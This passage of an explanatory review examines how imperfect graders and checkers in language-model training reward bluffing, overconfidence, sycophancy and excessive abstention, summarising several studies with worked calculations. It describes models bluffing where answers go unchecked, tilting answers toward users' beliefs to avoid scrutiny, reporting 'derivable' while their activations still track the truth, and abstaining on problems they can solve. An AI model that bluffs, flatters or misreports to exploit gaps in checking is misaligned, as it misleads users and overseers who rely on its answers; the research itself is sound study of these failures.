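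The rate of false rejections also varies by subject. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. These checkers often reject right answers written in a different format, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". If they accepted no wrong answers, a model that was right 90% of the time would score best by stating 77% to 84% confidence in mathematics and 32% to 52% in science.

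False rejections can also make a model hedge too much. If raters reject more than 40% of right answers, even a confident answer that is certain to be right gets an average reward below 0.6, so a hedge worth 0.6 is always the better choice. The science checkers rejected more than 40% of right answers.

Penalties add to the problem because right answers sometimes receive them too. Suppose a developer subtracts 2 points for each error that raters report, to make up for a detection rate of 0.3. If the raters also reject 15% of right answers, an answer that is certain to be right scores only 0.55 points on average.

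### Grading that gives no credit for doubt

As with all-or-nothing automatic checks, a confident guess can score better than a hedge even when the grader catches every error, because the hedge gets no credit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this central to their explanation of why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank.

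They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

The argument concerns benchmarks more than raters. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so they may reject a method that reduces bluffing if it also lowers accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, uses 4,326 factual questions to show how this could happen.

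The test used four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a simple method to reduce bluffing, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. Accuracy fell and the average score rose for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

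Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the grader will score it. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, with nothing for abstaining, creates the same incentive. For example, a reward of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for errors. The threshold t is the same as the hedging threshold when every error is caught, since p < 1 − (1 − h)/c becomes p < h when c is 1.

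Missed errors would weaken the proposal. If a rubric sets the threshold for answering at 75% confidence but the grader catches only half of all errors, the model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models used as graders may occasionally score a bluff as correct. Four of the ten benchmarks they examined used such graders.

The four models abstained more often when the instructions offered more for abstaining, but not often enough. When an error carried the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, every model scored below zero without the double-checking method and would have scored higher by never answering. This shows that the models were overconfident, but not that benchmarks caused this, because the researchers tested finished models and did not train any under different scoring schemes.

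Kalai and colleagues also explain why some questions have a low p. A model learns facts that appear often in its training text more reliably than facts that appear once. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Grading that gives no credit for doubt should encourage bluffing in every domain, so it doesn't explain uneven calibration by itself. The incentive to bluff becomes uneven when raters catch errors or reward hedging more often in some domains than in others. Calibration may be especially poor for obscure facts, since a fact that is rare in the training text may also be hard for a rater to look up.

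### When people check the answers that surprise them

The detection rate can also vary within a domain if raters check unexpected answers more carefully. Suppose a rater catches 30% of errors in answers that match her belief and 90% in answers that contradict it. On a yes-or-no question, a model would get more reward on average by agreeing with her whenever her belief had more than a 25% chance of being right, even though she doesn't reward agreement itself, because she misses more errors in answers she agrees with.

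*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a more elaborate model. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they already believe. In the paper's model, users do the checking after a product's release, rather than raters during training, and the company cares about its reputation rather than a rater's score.

In Cheng and Reshidi's setup, a company advertises how reliable its language model is, but the model may be less reliable in the user's own domain. They measure reliability by a number β, the share of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) that the model's evidence removes. An honest estimate moves that share of the way from the user's initial belief to the figure the evidence suggests. Suppose a freelancer expects to owe $5,000 in tax, and the model's evidence suggests $9,000. If the advertised β is 0.8,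 she would expect an estimate of $8,200 from this evidence. If the true β for tax is only 0.5, the honest estimate is $7,000.

The user does not know which kind of model she is using. The company chooses in advance how the less reliable model will turn its honest estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy. She then judges from the answer, and from the truth if she checks, how likely it is that the model is as reliable as advertised. The company tries to keep that judgement as favourable as possible, which means minimising a loss with three parts:

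1. **The pattern of answers.** This part measures how much the model's answers, taken over many questions, differ in distribution from those of a model as reliable as advertised.
2. **Exposure to checks.** Each check costs the company some reputation even if the answer was honest, because a less reliable model's estimates tend to land further from the truth. This part is the average cost of a check, D₀, multiplied by how often users check.
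3. **Distortion.** Moving an answer away from the honest estimate makes a check more damaging. The cost rises with the square of the distance and counts only when the user checks.

The cost of a check depends on R, the less reliable model's remaining uncertainty divided by that of the advertised one:

D₀ = ½(R − 1 − ln R).

In the tax example, R is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, so D₀, the average fall in the log-odds that the model is as reliable as advertised, is about 0.29. A fall of that size would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

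If users check every answer at the same rate, the second part of the loss is the same whatever the company does, so only the pattern of answers and the distortion matter. More reliable models give bolder estimates because they rely less on what the user already believed, so the company can make a weaker model look better by exaggerating. With no checks, the best policy would turn the honest estimate of $7,000 into about $7,530.

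Checking reduces the exaggeration but cannot remove it. Even if the freelancer checked every answer, the best policy would report about $7,190. Doubling a very small exaggeration roughly doubles its benefit but quadruples its penalty, so some exaggeration is always worthwhile.

The direction can change if users check surprising answers more often. Users then check answers close to their own beliefs less often, and each avoided check saves D₀ on average. If this saving outweighs the gain from looking bold, the company does best to move some answers towards what the user believes.

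Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with an advertised β of 0.97 and a true β of 0.3. Users rarely check answers that match their beliefs and check about a quarter of those that differ greatly from them. The best policy leans towards the user's belief in about 85% of cases and exaggerates in the rest. A check costs about 9.6 here, over 30 times as much as in the tax example, so the example shows the effect under conditions that favour it.

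Sycophancy is harder to guarantee with less extreme values. Cheng and Reshidi give a sufficient condition for some sycophancy when the chance of a check rises very steeply from a base rate to certainty. With the values from the tax example, the condition holds only if the base rate is below about 20%. With an advertised β of 0.97 and a true β of 0.3, it holds for any base rate below about 94%.

Their model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It fades as the language model's reliability on a topic approaches the advertised level, and also as that reliability approaches zero, where the company has to exaggerate most answers to make the language model look informed. A larger gap between advertised and actual reliability therefore doesn't always mean more sycophancy. Measuring sycophancy by topic can show whether it varies, but other causes, such as raters who simply like agreement,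 could produce similar differences.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The shift from exaggeration to sycophancy depends on how people check. Cheng and Reshidi take the pattern of checking as given, and show that a rational user who only wanted an accurate estimate would check surprising answers less. A surprising answer is more likely to come from the more reliable model, so she has less to learn by checking it. For a rational user to check surprising answers more, the stakes must rise fast enough as answers become more surprising. This might happen if her boss would blame her for a mistake only when she departed from the usual practice.

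Evidence on when people check answers is mixed. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 38.9% of people said that high stakes led them to double-check a chatbot's answers. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only answers that seemed obviously false. If the freelancer checks all tax answers equally because money is at stake, Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts exaggeration rather than sycophancy.

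The exaggeration result depends on the type of question. Cheng and Reshidi contrast their model with an earlier one by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which a source reports which of two things is true. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 70% of questions. A perfect source says "yes" 70% of the time, while an honest source that is right 80% of the time says it only 62% of the time. Even if people check at a constant rate, the weaker source can look better by saying "yes", the answer they expect, more often. A question about whether an expense is deductible may fit this earlier model better than a question about how much tax is due.

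The assumption that users know the company's policy is harder to defend. Users need to know it to judge whether an answer is typical of a reliable model or a weaker one, and real users rarely do. Cheng and Reshidi also assume that a check reveals the truth exactly. They argue that a less informative check would weaken the evidence against the model, but the company would still have a reason to avoid scrutiny.

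The argument about reputation may not apply to training, because raters judge individual answers and don't need to decide whether the model is as good as advertised. The yes-or-no example requires only that raters catch fewer errors in answers they expected.

### One rule for every domain

The calculations so far also assume that a model can use a different policy in each domain. If it learned a single rule instead, its incentives would depend on the average detection rate. Suppose half the questions come from arithmetic, where c is 0.9, and half from tax law, where c is 0.3, and the model is right 60% of the time in both. With a single rule, it would get its best Brier score by stating 76% everywhere, rather than the 64% in arithmetic and 88% in tax law that would be best with separate policies. Its average overconfidence would be 16 points in both cases.

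The effect on hedging could be larger. With h at 0.6 and an average detection rate of 0.6, hedging has a higher expected reward than bluffing only when the chance of being right is below 0.33. A model with an even chance of being right would therefore bluff in both domains, although it would hedge in arithmetic if it had a separate rule for each domain. But if 90% of the questions came from arithmetic, the average detection rate would be 0.84 and the threshold would be 0.52, so the model would hedge in both.

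## What reinforcement learning does when one answer goes unchecked

The calculations so far compare the average rewards of fixed policies. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many small steps, and early in training the model may drop a behaviour that would have earned more reward later. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this happens when an automatic checker can confirm one answer but not the other.

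In one task, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it works. If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. It receives a reward of r if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check, because tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. The model therefore receives b even when it calls a buggy function correct.

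One function should compute a term of an arithmetic progression, but Bottman and Oblomkov had changed "n − 1" to "n − 2". The fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2 is 9, but the altered function returns 7. A model that names this input earns a reward of r.

### Comparing answers within a group

Bottman and Oblomkov used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. As *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes, GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage, then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but Bottman and Oblomkov left out this step.

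Suppose that k of the n answers about a buggy function are bluffs and the rest offer counterexamples, each valid with probability p. The group's average reward is expected to be (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

bluff: (b − pr)(n − k)/n

counterexample: (pr − b)k/n

Both change sign at pr/b = 1, whatever the mix of answers. Training favours counterexamples above this value and bluffs below it. The threshold resembles the one for hedging, except that the bluff now earns the fixed reward.

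One coding model in the study gave valid counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning. If b is 0.5, r must exceed about 0.68 (0.5/0.735) for an attempted counterexample to get a higher average reward than a bluff. In a group of two bluffs and six attempted counterexamples, an r of 0.6 would give each bluff an expected advantage of 0.044 and each attempt −0.015. With r at 0.8, each bluff would get −0.066 and each attempt 0.022.

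### The pull of correct programs

Half of the functions in training have no bug, so "correct" is the right answer for them. Rewarding that answer on working functions also makes it more likely on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the condition. A training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW₁/W₂ for the coding task.

W₁ measures how undecided the model is about working functions, and W₂ measures the same for buggy functions. If the model answers "buggy" with probability h, a function adds h(1 − h) to the total for its class. This weight is 0.25 if both verdicts are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one, because a group of identical verdicts provides no comparison between verdicts. The success rate p̃ is the average of p over buggy functions, weighted by h(1 − h).

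The coupling, s, measures how far an update on a working function moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to how far an update on another buggy function moves it. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated s from gradients, the directions in which each example would change the model's parameters. For the coding model, s was 0.89, so the verdicts on working and buggy functions moved almost together.

That model started with κ at about 0.92 and p̃ at 0.67. If b is 0.5, r would have to exceed about 1.43, rather than 0.68, for honesty to rise from the first step. But κ shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for working functions. If r is between 0.68 and 1.43, the theory therefore predicts that the model will bluff more at first and then recover, if it is still attempting counterexamples by then.

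To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model on buggy functions alone, with pr/b at 1.25. After ten steps it called 92% of new buggy functions buggy, compared with 26% when training included working functions. By step 30 it also called every working function buggy. This was a single short run, but it shows that training on one class can change the model's answers about a class left out of training.

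The derivation assumes small updates and uses class averages in place of each function's influence on every other. It predicts the direction of a step, but not where a long training run will end.

### Testing the threshold on three tasks

The main experiments used a logic task in which the model decides whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. An answer of "derivable" earned a reward of 1 with a valid proof and b without one, while "underivable" earned r only with a valid list of everything that does follow. A program could have checked both verdicts, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded unproved claims of "derivable" to imitate programming, where a verdict of "correct" goes unchecked. They made each underivable problem by changing one statement in a derivable one.

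They trained Qwen2.5-3B on proofs two or three levels deep, and two other small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on the coding task. In a third task, Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer school mathematics problems or reply "I don't know". For some logic runs, they first raised p by rewarding only valid proofs and lists in training.

They measured honesty as the share of new underivable problems or buggy functions that the model judged correctly or, in mathematics, the share of problems it attempted. A run survived if this share ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. The table shows where the outcomes changed as pr/b rose, with p measured before the run.

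| Task and model | p | Highest pr/b at which all runs collapsed | Lowest pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, after extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
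| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. The coding results locate the threshold only roughly, because at a ratio of 1.25 both models bluffed much more at first and were still recovering when training ended. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from catching 66% of bugs to catching none, then recovered to 39% by step 100. Many of the figures in the table come from only one run each.

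### Why some models recovered

Below the threshold, training on a group that contains both kinds of answer favours the bluff on average, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so training also makes honest attempts more reliable. The race in the paper's title is between these two effects. If p rises above b/r before honest attempts disappear, training starts to favour honesty again.

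To check whether the size of the reward explained this improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery as a control. It gave honest verdicts a reward of r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p. The average reward was the same at first, but a valid attempt was rewarded no more than an invalid one.

Nine pairs of logic runs started below the threshold. With the checker, five runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed. With the lottery, all nine collapsed. In the four pairs with pr/b at 0.95, the checker runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest before ending at 68% to 85%. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06.

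Near the end of those four runs, the model's attempts were valid about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of these points to better answers and 1 to attempting easier problems.

Before running the harder logic task at a ratio of 0.92, they also recorded predictions from a simulation fitted to other runs. Each run with the checker would have a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and all the lottery runs would collapse. The three checker runs ended at 20% to 47% honest, and the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

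The race suggests a training schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". A developer first rewards honest answers enough to keep pr/b above 1, waits for p to rise, and then lowers r. On the harder logic task, the generous phase was training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and it raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At r/b = 1.39, this raised pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07. Three runs from this model stayed at least 67% honest throughout, whereas the three that started at the lower ratio fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

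A separate test on the easier task suggests that the checker matters in the generous phase too. After generous training with a lottery, p stayed at about 0.76. When the researchers then cut the reward and switched on the checker, honesty dipped to 29% before ending at 83%. After generous training with the checker, honesty never fell below 89%.

### Paying too much for finding bugs

The reward for counterexamples can be too large, even though raising it helps to meet the condition pr/b > 1. A strong push towards "buggy" spreads to working functions, just as the push towards "correct" spreads to buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov used the measured couplings to predict that the two coding models would start to call working functions buggy once pr/b passed about 2.2.

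At a ratio of 2, the models still called 79% and 78% of working functions correct after training, compared with 80% and 74% before. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B caught 93% of bugs at the higher ratio, up from 74% at the lower one, but its overall accuracy on an equal mix of working and buggy functions was 69%, down from about 76%.

The ceiling for these models was barely above the ratio at which honesty rises from the first step, about 2.1, so a developer could hardly choose a single ratio that avoided both the early bluffing and the later false alarms. In the logic task, a correct verdict of "derivable" with a valid proof earned more than a bluff, and the predicted ceiling was higher, at about 4. Ratios of up to 3 did little harm in that task.

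### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable, or it may still be able to tell but have stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate on the easier logic task, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

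The probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classed 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. Its scores had shifted towards "derivable", much as missed errors can distort confidence figures without changing their ranking.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth and are bluffing. The AUROC shows that the information is still in the activations, but it doesn't show what the model believes in Ren and colleagues' sense. Training may have changed only what the model reports, or it may also have shifted the model's own estimate towards "derivable". The probe was also linear and read the activations at only one position in the text.

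### When "I don't know" goes unchecked

In the mathematics task, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −λ and "I don't know" earned 0. The cautious answer was now the unchecked one, because "I don't know" earned the same reward whether or not the model could have solved the problem.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Abstaining then earns b = λ and a right answer earns r = 1 + λ. At this model's starting accuracy of p = 70.1%, the ratio pr/b equals 1 when λ = p/(1 − p) = 2.34.

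With a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. With four times the original penalty, about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At first, attempting every problem would have lost about 2.1 points per problem, so abstaining on everything was an improvement. But the model could have earned more by still attempting the problems it reliably solved.

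With a milder penalty, the model abstained more selectively. At λ = 2.9, just beyond the threshold, it still answered 94% of problems. It abstained on 11% of those it had solved at most five times out of eight, but on only 1% of the others. Its accuracy rose enough during training to make answering worthwhile, as in the logic runs that recovered, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery to confirm that this was the cause.

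In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) traced how caution spreads from hard questions to easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of trivia questions where answering every question would lose points on average. Within ten steps, the model's median chance of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

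A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent this collapse, because it weakened along with the reward signal as answers became rare. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate adjustable setting for each question would not collapse in this way under the basic algorithm, so the collapse depends on what the questions share. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

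Standard GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards, which creates a further problem. If seven of the eight responses in a group are abstentions, the one answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty that should make 90% the threshold.

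Excessive caution can also be temporary. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers. The model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that both results could depend on whether answers improve faster than abstention grows, and that a lottery could test this.

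The choice of algorithm also affects how often a model takes the safe option. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small neural network for reaching either a difficult goal or an easy safe square in a maze. With a method similar to GRPO, the network nearly stopped going to the safe square when the reward for it was 0.1, and always went there when the reward was 0.3 or more. A language model trained with the same method learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training data. With a different objective, designed to keep the learning signal from fading, the model solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

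### From verdicts to subjects

These collapses differ from the effects of random checking errors. With random errors, training still favours right answers as long as c is greater than f. Rad and colleagues find that, within that range, the errors change how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. They added random errors to a checker for Python programs and confirmed that learning reverses once c falls below f.

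Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied checkers that consistently give the wrong reward to answers with a particular property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stalled or collapsed, and a checker's average error rate was not enough to predict which would happen. A rater who misses the same kind of tax error every time may therefore affect training differently from one who misses errors at random.

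*Honesty Is a Race* used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained them for at most 200 steps per run. Its tasks were also artificial. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that could expose every bug but chose not to run them when the model answered "correct", so every bug represented one that real tests would miss.

The most important difference between these experiments and uneven checking by raters is that checking varied by verdict, not by subject. The verdict "correct" went unchecked for every function. The experiments therefore show how an unchecked answer can spread within a task, but not whether careful checking of arithmetic would reduce bluffing about tax law.

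GRPO never compares a tax answer with an arithmetic answer, because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. Corrections in arithmetic could affect tax law only through what the model shares between the two subjects. The coupling was close to 1 in the coding task, but the prompts there had the same format and the same two verdicts, so it could be much lower between arithmetic and tax law. If it were 0.2, bluffing in tax law would fall only if the push towards hedging in arithmetic were more than five times as strong as the push towards bluffing in tax law.

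## What reward models and language models share between domains

The same reward model may score answers in both arithmetic and tax law, and the language model may use some of the same features for both. This sharing can spread the effects of careful checking in arithmetic to tax law, but it can also spread the effects of careless checking in tax law to arithmetic.

### How sharing can help or harm

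In the earlier example, the model is right 60% of the time in both subjects, and raters catch 90% of its errors in arithmetic and 30% in tax law. Each subject supplies half of the questions. A third case falls between separate rules for the two subjects and a single rule for both: the model has an internal cue that identifies the subject correctly 80% of the time.

| What the model learns | Confidence in arithmetic | Confidence in tax law | Overconfidence in each |
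|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 64% | 88% | 4 and 28 points |
| Partly shared rules | 72% | 80% | 12 and 20 points |
| One rule | 76% | 76% | 16 and 16 points |

The average overconfidence is 16 points in every row, so sharing only moves some of it from tax law to arithmetic. Whether this is a good trade depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions came from arithmetic, a single rule would set confidence at about 66% everywhere. Overconfidence would fall from 28 points to 6 in tax law and rise by about 2 points in arithmetic. If 90% came from tax law, the single rule would set confidence at about 86%, and overconfidence in arithmetic would rise from 4 points to 26.

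Training favours separate rules, but only slightly. Their expected Brier score against the raters' verdicts is 0.168, compared with 0.182 for the single rule. A model that starts with one rule would therefore improve its score only a little by splitting it, and a short training run might end before the split happens.

A current language model can easily tell a tax question from an arithmetic problem. Whether it learns separate rules for the two probably depends more on which of its internal features training changes than on its ability to recognise the subject.

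### Reward models that favour confident answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 among the early evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating their word probabilities on fewer answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues studied a related problem, that models give too high a figure when asked how sure they are, and looked for its source in the reward model.

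Their test used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10 and attached a random number to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In some comparisons the two answers differed only in that number, and in others the better answer had low confidence and the worse one high.

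The table gives percentages calculated from their counts. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained with direct preference optimisation, and it can also serve as a reward model. The last row shows the Llama-3 reward model after one of the corrections Leng and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Picks the better answer, no confidence stated | Picks the better answer when only the worse one is confident | Prefers high confidence on a better answer | Prefers high confidence on a worse answer |
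|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3 reward model, corrected | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |

A reward model should prefer high confidence on good answers, so the fault is in the last column. ArmoRM could distinguish better answers from worse ones, but a high stated confidence often reversed its choice.

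Raters probably did not teach the reward models this preference directly, since Leng and colleagues note that the training data for reward models generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence figure and answers that state one. The reward models presumably learned a preference from other kinds of answers, perhaps for assertive writing, and extended it to confidence figures, which raters had seldom judged.

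### Two corrections

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model used with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments. The training data contain high-confidence and low-confidence copies of each answer, and the reward model learns to prefer the high-confidence copy of a better answer and the low-confidence copy of a worse one.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence figure from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for what remains, and compares this with Δ, a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

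r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.6 if it states 20%. For an answer one point below the average, the 90% figure costs 0.8 and the 20% figure earns 0.6.

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B when it reasoned step by step. For all three trained versions, training included some prompts that asked for a confidence figure.

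| Test | Before RLHF | Uncorrected reward | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Object counting | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The uncorrected reward raised the ECE on four tests and lowered it on mathematics and counting. But accuracy also rose on those two, from 55% to 74% in mathematics and from 54% to 66% in counting. Those gains would have lowered the ECE even for a model that always reported full confidence.

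This appears to be roughly what happened. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and its ECE add up to its average stated confidence. After training with the uncorrected reward, the sum was 0.998 in mathematics and 1.000 in counting. On the other four tests, it rose from between 0.86 and 0.95 to between 0.96 and 0.99. The model had apparently learned to state nearly full confidence about everything, so the large differences in ECE between tests mostly reflect differences in its accuracy.

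A version trained without requests for confidence had a lower ECE than the starting model on five of these six tests, so RLHF did not worsen calibration in every case. ECE rose most clearly when training included requests for confidence and an uncorrected reward model scored the replies.

Both corrections lowered the ECE on all six tests compared with the uncorrected reward, but they improved ranking less. The AUROC for the corrected versions of Llama3-8B never exceeded 0.67, and on CommonsenseQA it was slightly lower than before RLHF. Some of the improvement in ECE therefore seems to come from lower confidence overall rather than from better identification of wrong answers. Results were stronger when Leng and colleagues applied the PPO-M idea to a version of Mistral-7B trained with direct preference optimisation. In school mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and its ECE fell from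 0.42 to 0.19.

Neither method needs new answers marked right or wrong, which keeps costs down but means that both inherit the raters' mistakes. If raters accepted a wrong tax answer as the better of two, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer high confidence in it. Uneven checking creates a further problem for PPO-C, because it compares the scores of all answers with the same running average. In a subject where raters approve almost everything, answers would tend to score above that average, and the model would get higher rewards for sounding sure of them.

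The PPO-C formula isn't a proper scoring rule either. Its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model scores best by stating 100% whenever it expects to beat the average and 0% otherwise.

### One penalty for hedging in several subjects

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that newer reward models still penalise doubt. They tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard, on questions about common sense, school mathematics and general knowledge. They put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. A reward model that knows the subject should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

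All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then looked for the bias inside the models. They took the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers and calculated the average difference. This gives a direction p, a pattern of activation that distinguishes hedged wording from direct wording. To remove it from an answer's activations h, they computed

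h − (p · h)p,

which leaves everything except the part of h that lies along p.

With this direction removed, all five models penalised hedging less and more selectively. Where a model ranked the answers correctly without hedges, it still preferred the direct version, but where it ranked them wrongly, it now preferred the hedged one. The models therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful, and the general penalty on hedging had been overriding it.

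The same direction also changed scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test that includes chat and safety. Where the original and altered models disagreed, the altered ones tended to choose the answer that expressed more doubt, while average accuracy stayed at 70.1%. This suggests that the penalty applies to hedged wording across subjects. Such a reward model would discourage hedging in arithmetic as well as in tax law, even if raters had checked the arithmetic carefully. Fein and colleagues did not train language models against the altered reward models, so they did not measure how much the penalty affects a finished chatbot.

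Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, full removal raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 for another. Removing half as much from the second model raised its correlation to 0.33.

This treatment did not work well for sycophancy. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Fein and colleagues could not find a single direction whose removal reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. If sycophancy is spread across many features, it may transfer between subjects less evenly than the penalty for hedging does.

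### Success in a new subject for the wrong reason

A reward model can judge responses on a new subject well without having learned what its developers intended. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, a study of 69 pairs of training and test data. Their main reward model, built on LLaMA-30B, had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better.

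A reward model trained only on Python programming chose the better response to 84% of questions about American history. Larger models generalised better across such changes of subject. These results initially seemed to be evidence of a general skill.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicted with other likely preferences. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt also mentions a $100 reward for using them. The reward models often scored the disobedient response higher. They also gave higher scores to some common misconceptions, and to accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones. Larger models did no better on these tests.

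The reward models seemed to favour responses that resembled what a helpful or agreeable person might write on the internet. Across all the tests, LLaMA-30B's choices were right 66% of the time on average, but they matched a simple rule, "pick the more predictable text", 70% of the time. Clymer and colleagues were unsure why. The reward models may have learned the rule from their training data, but how closely they followed it correlated only weakly (0.2) with how well it worked on that data. Another possibility is that training picks up features common in internet text more easily.

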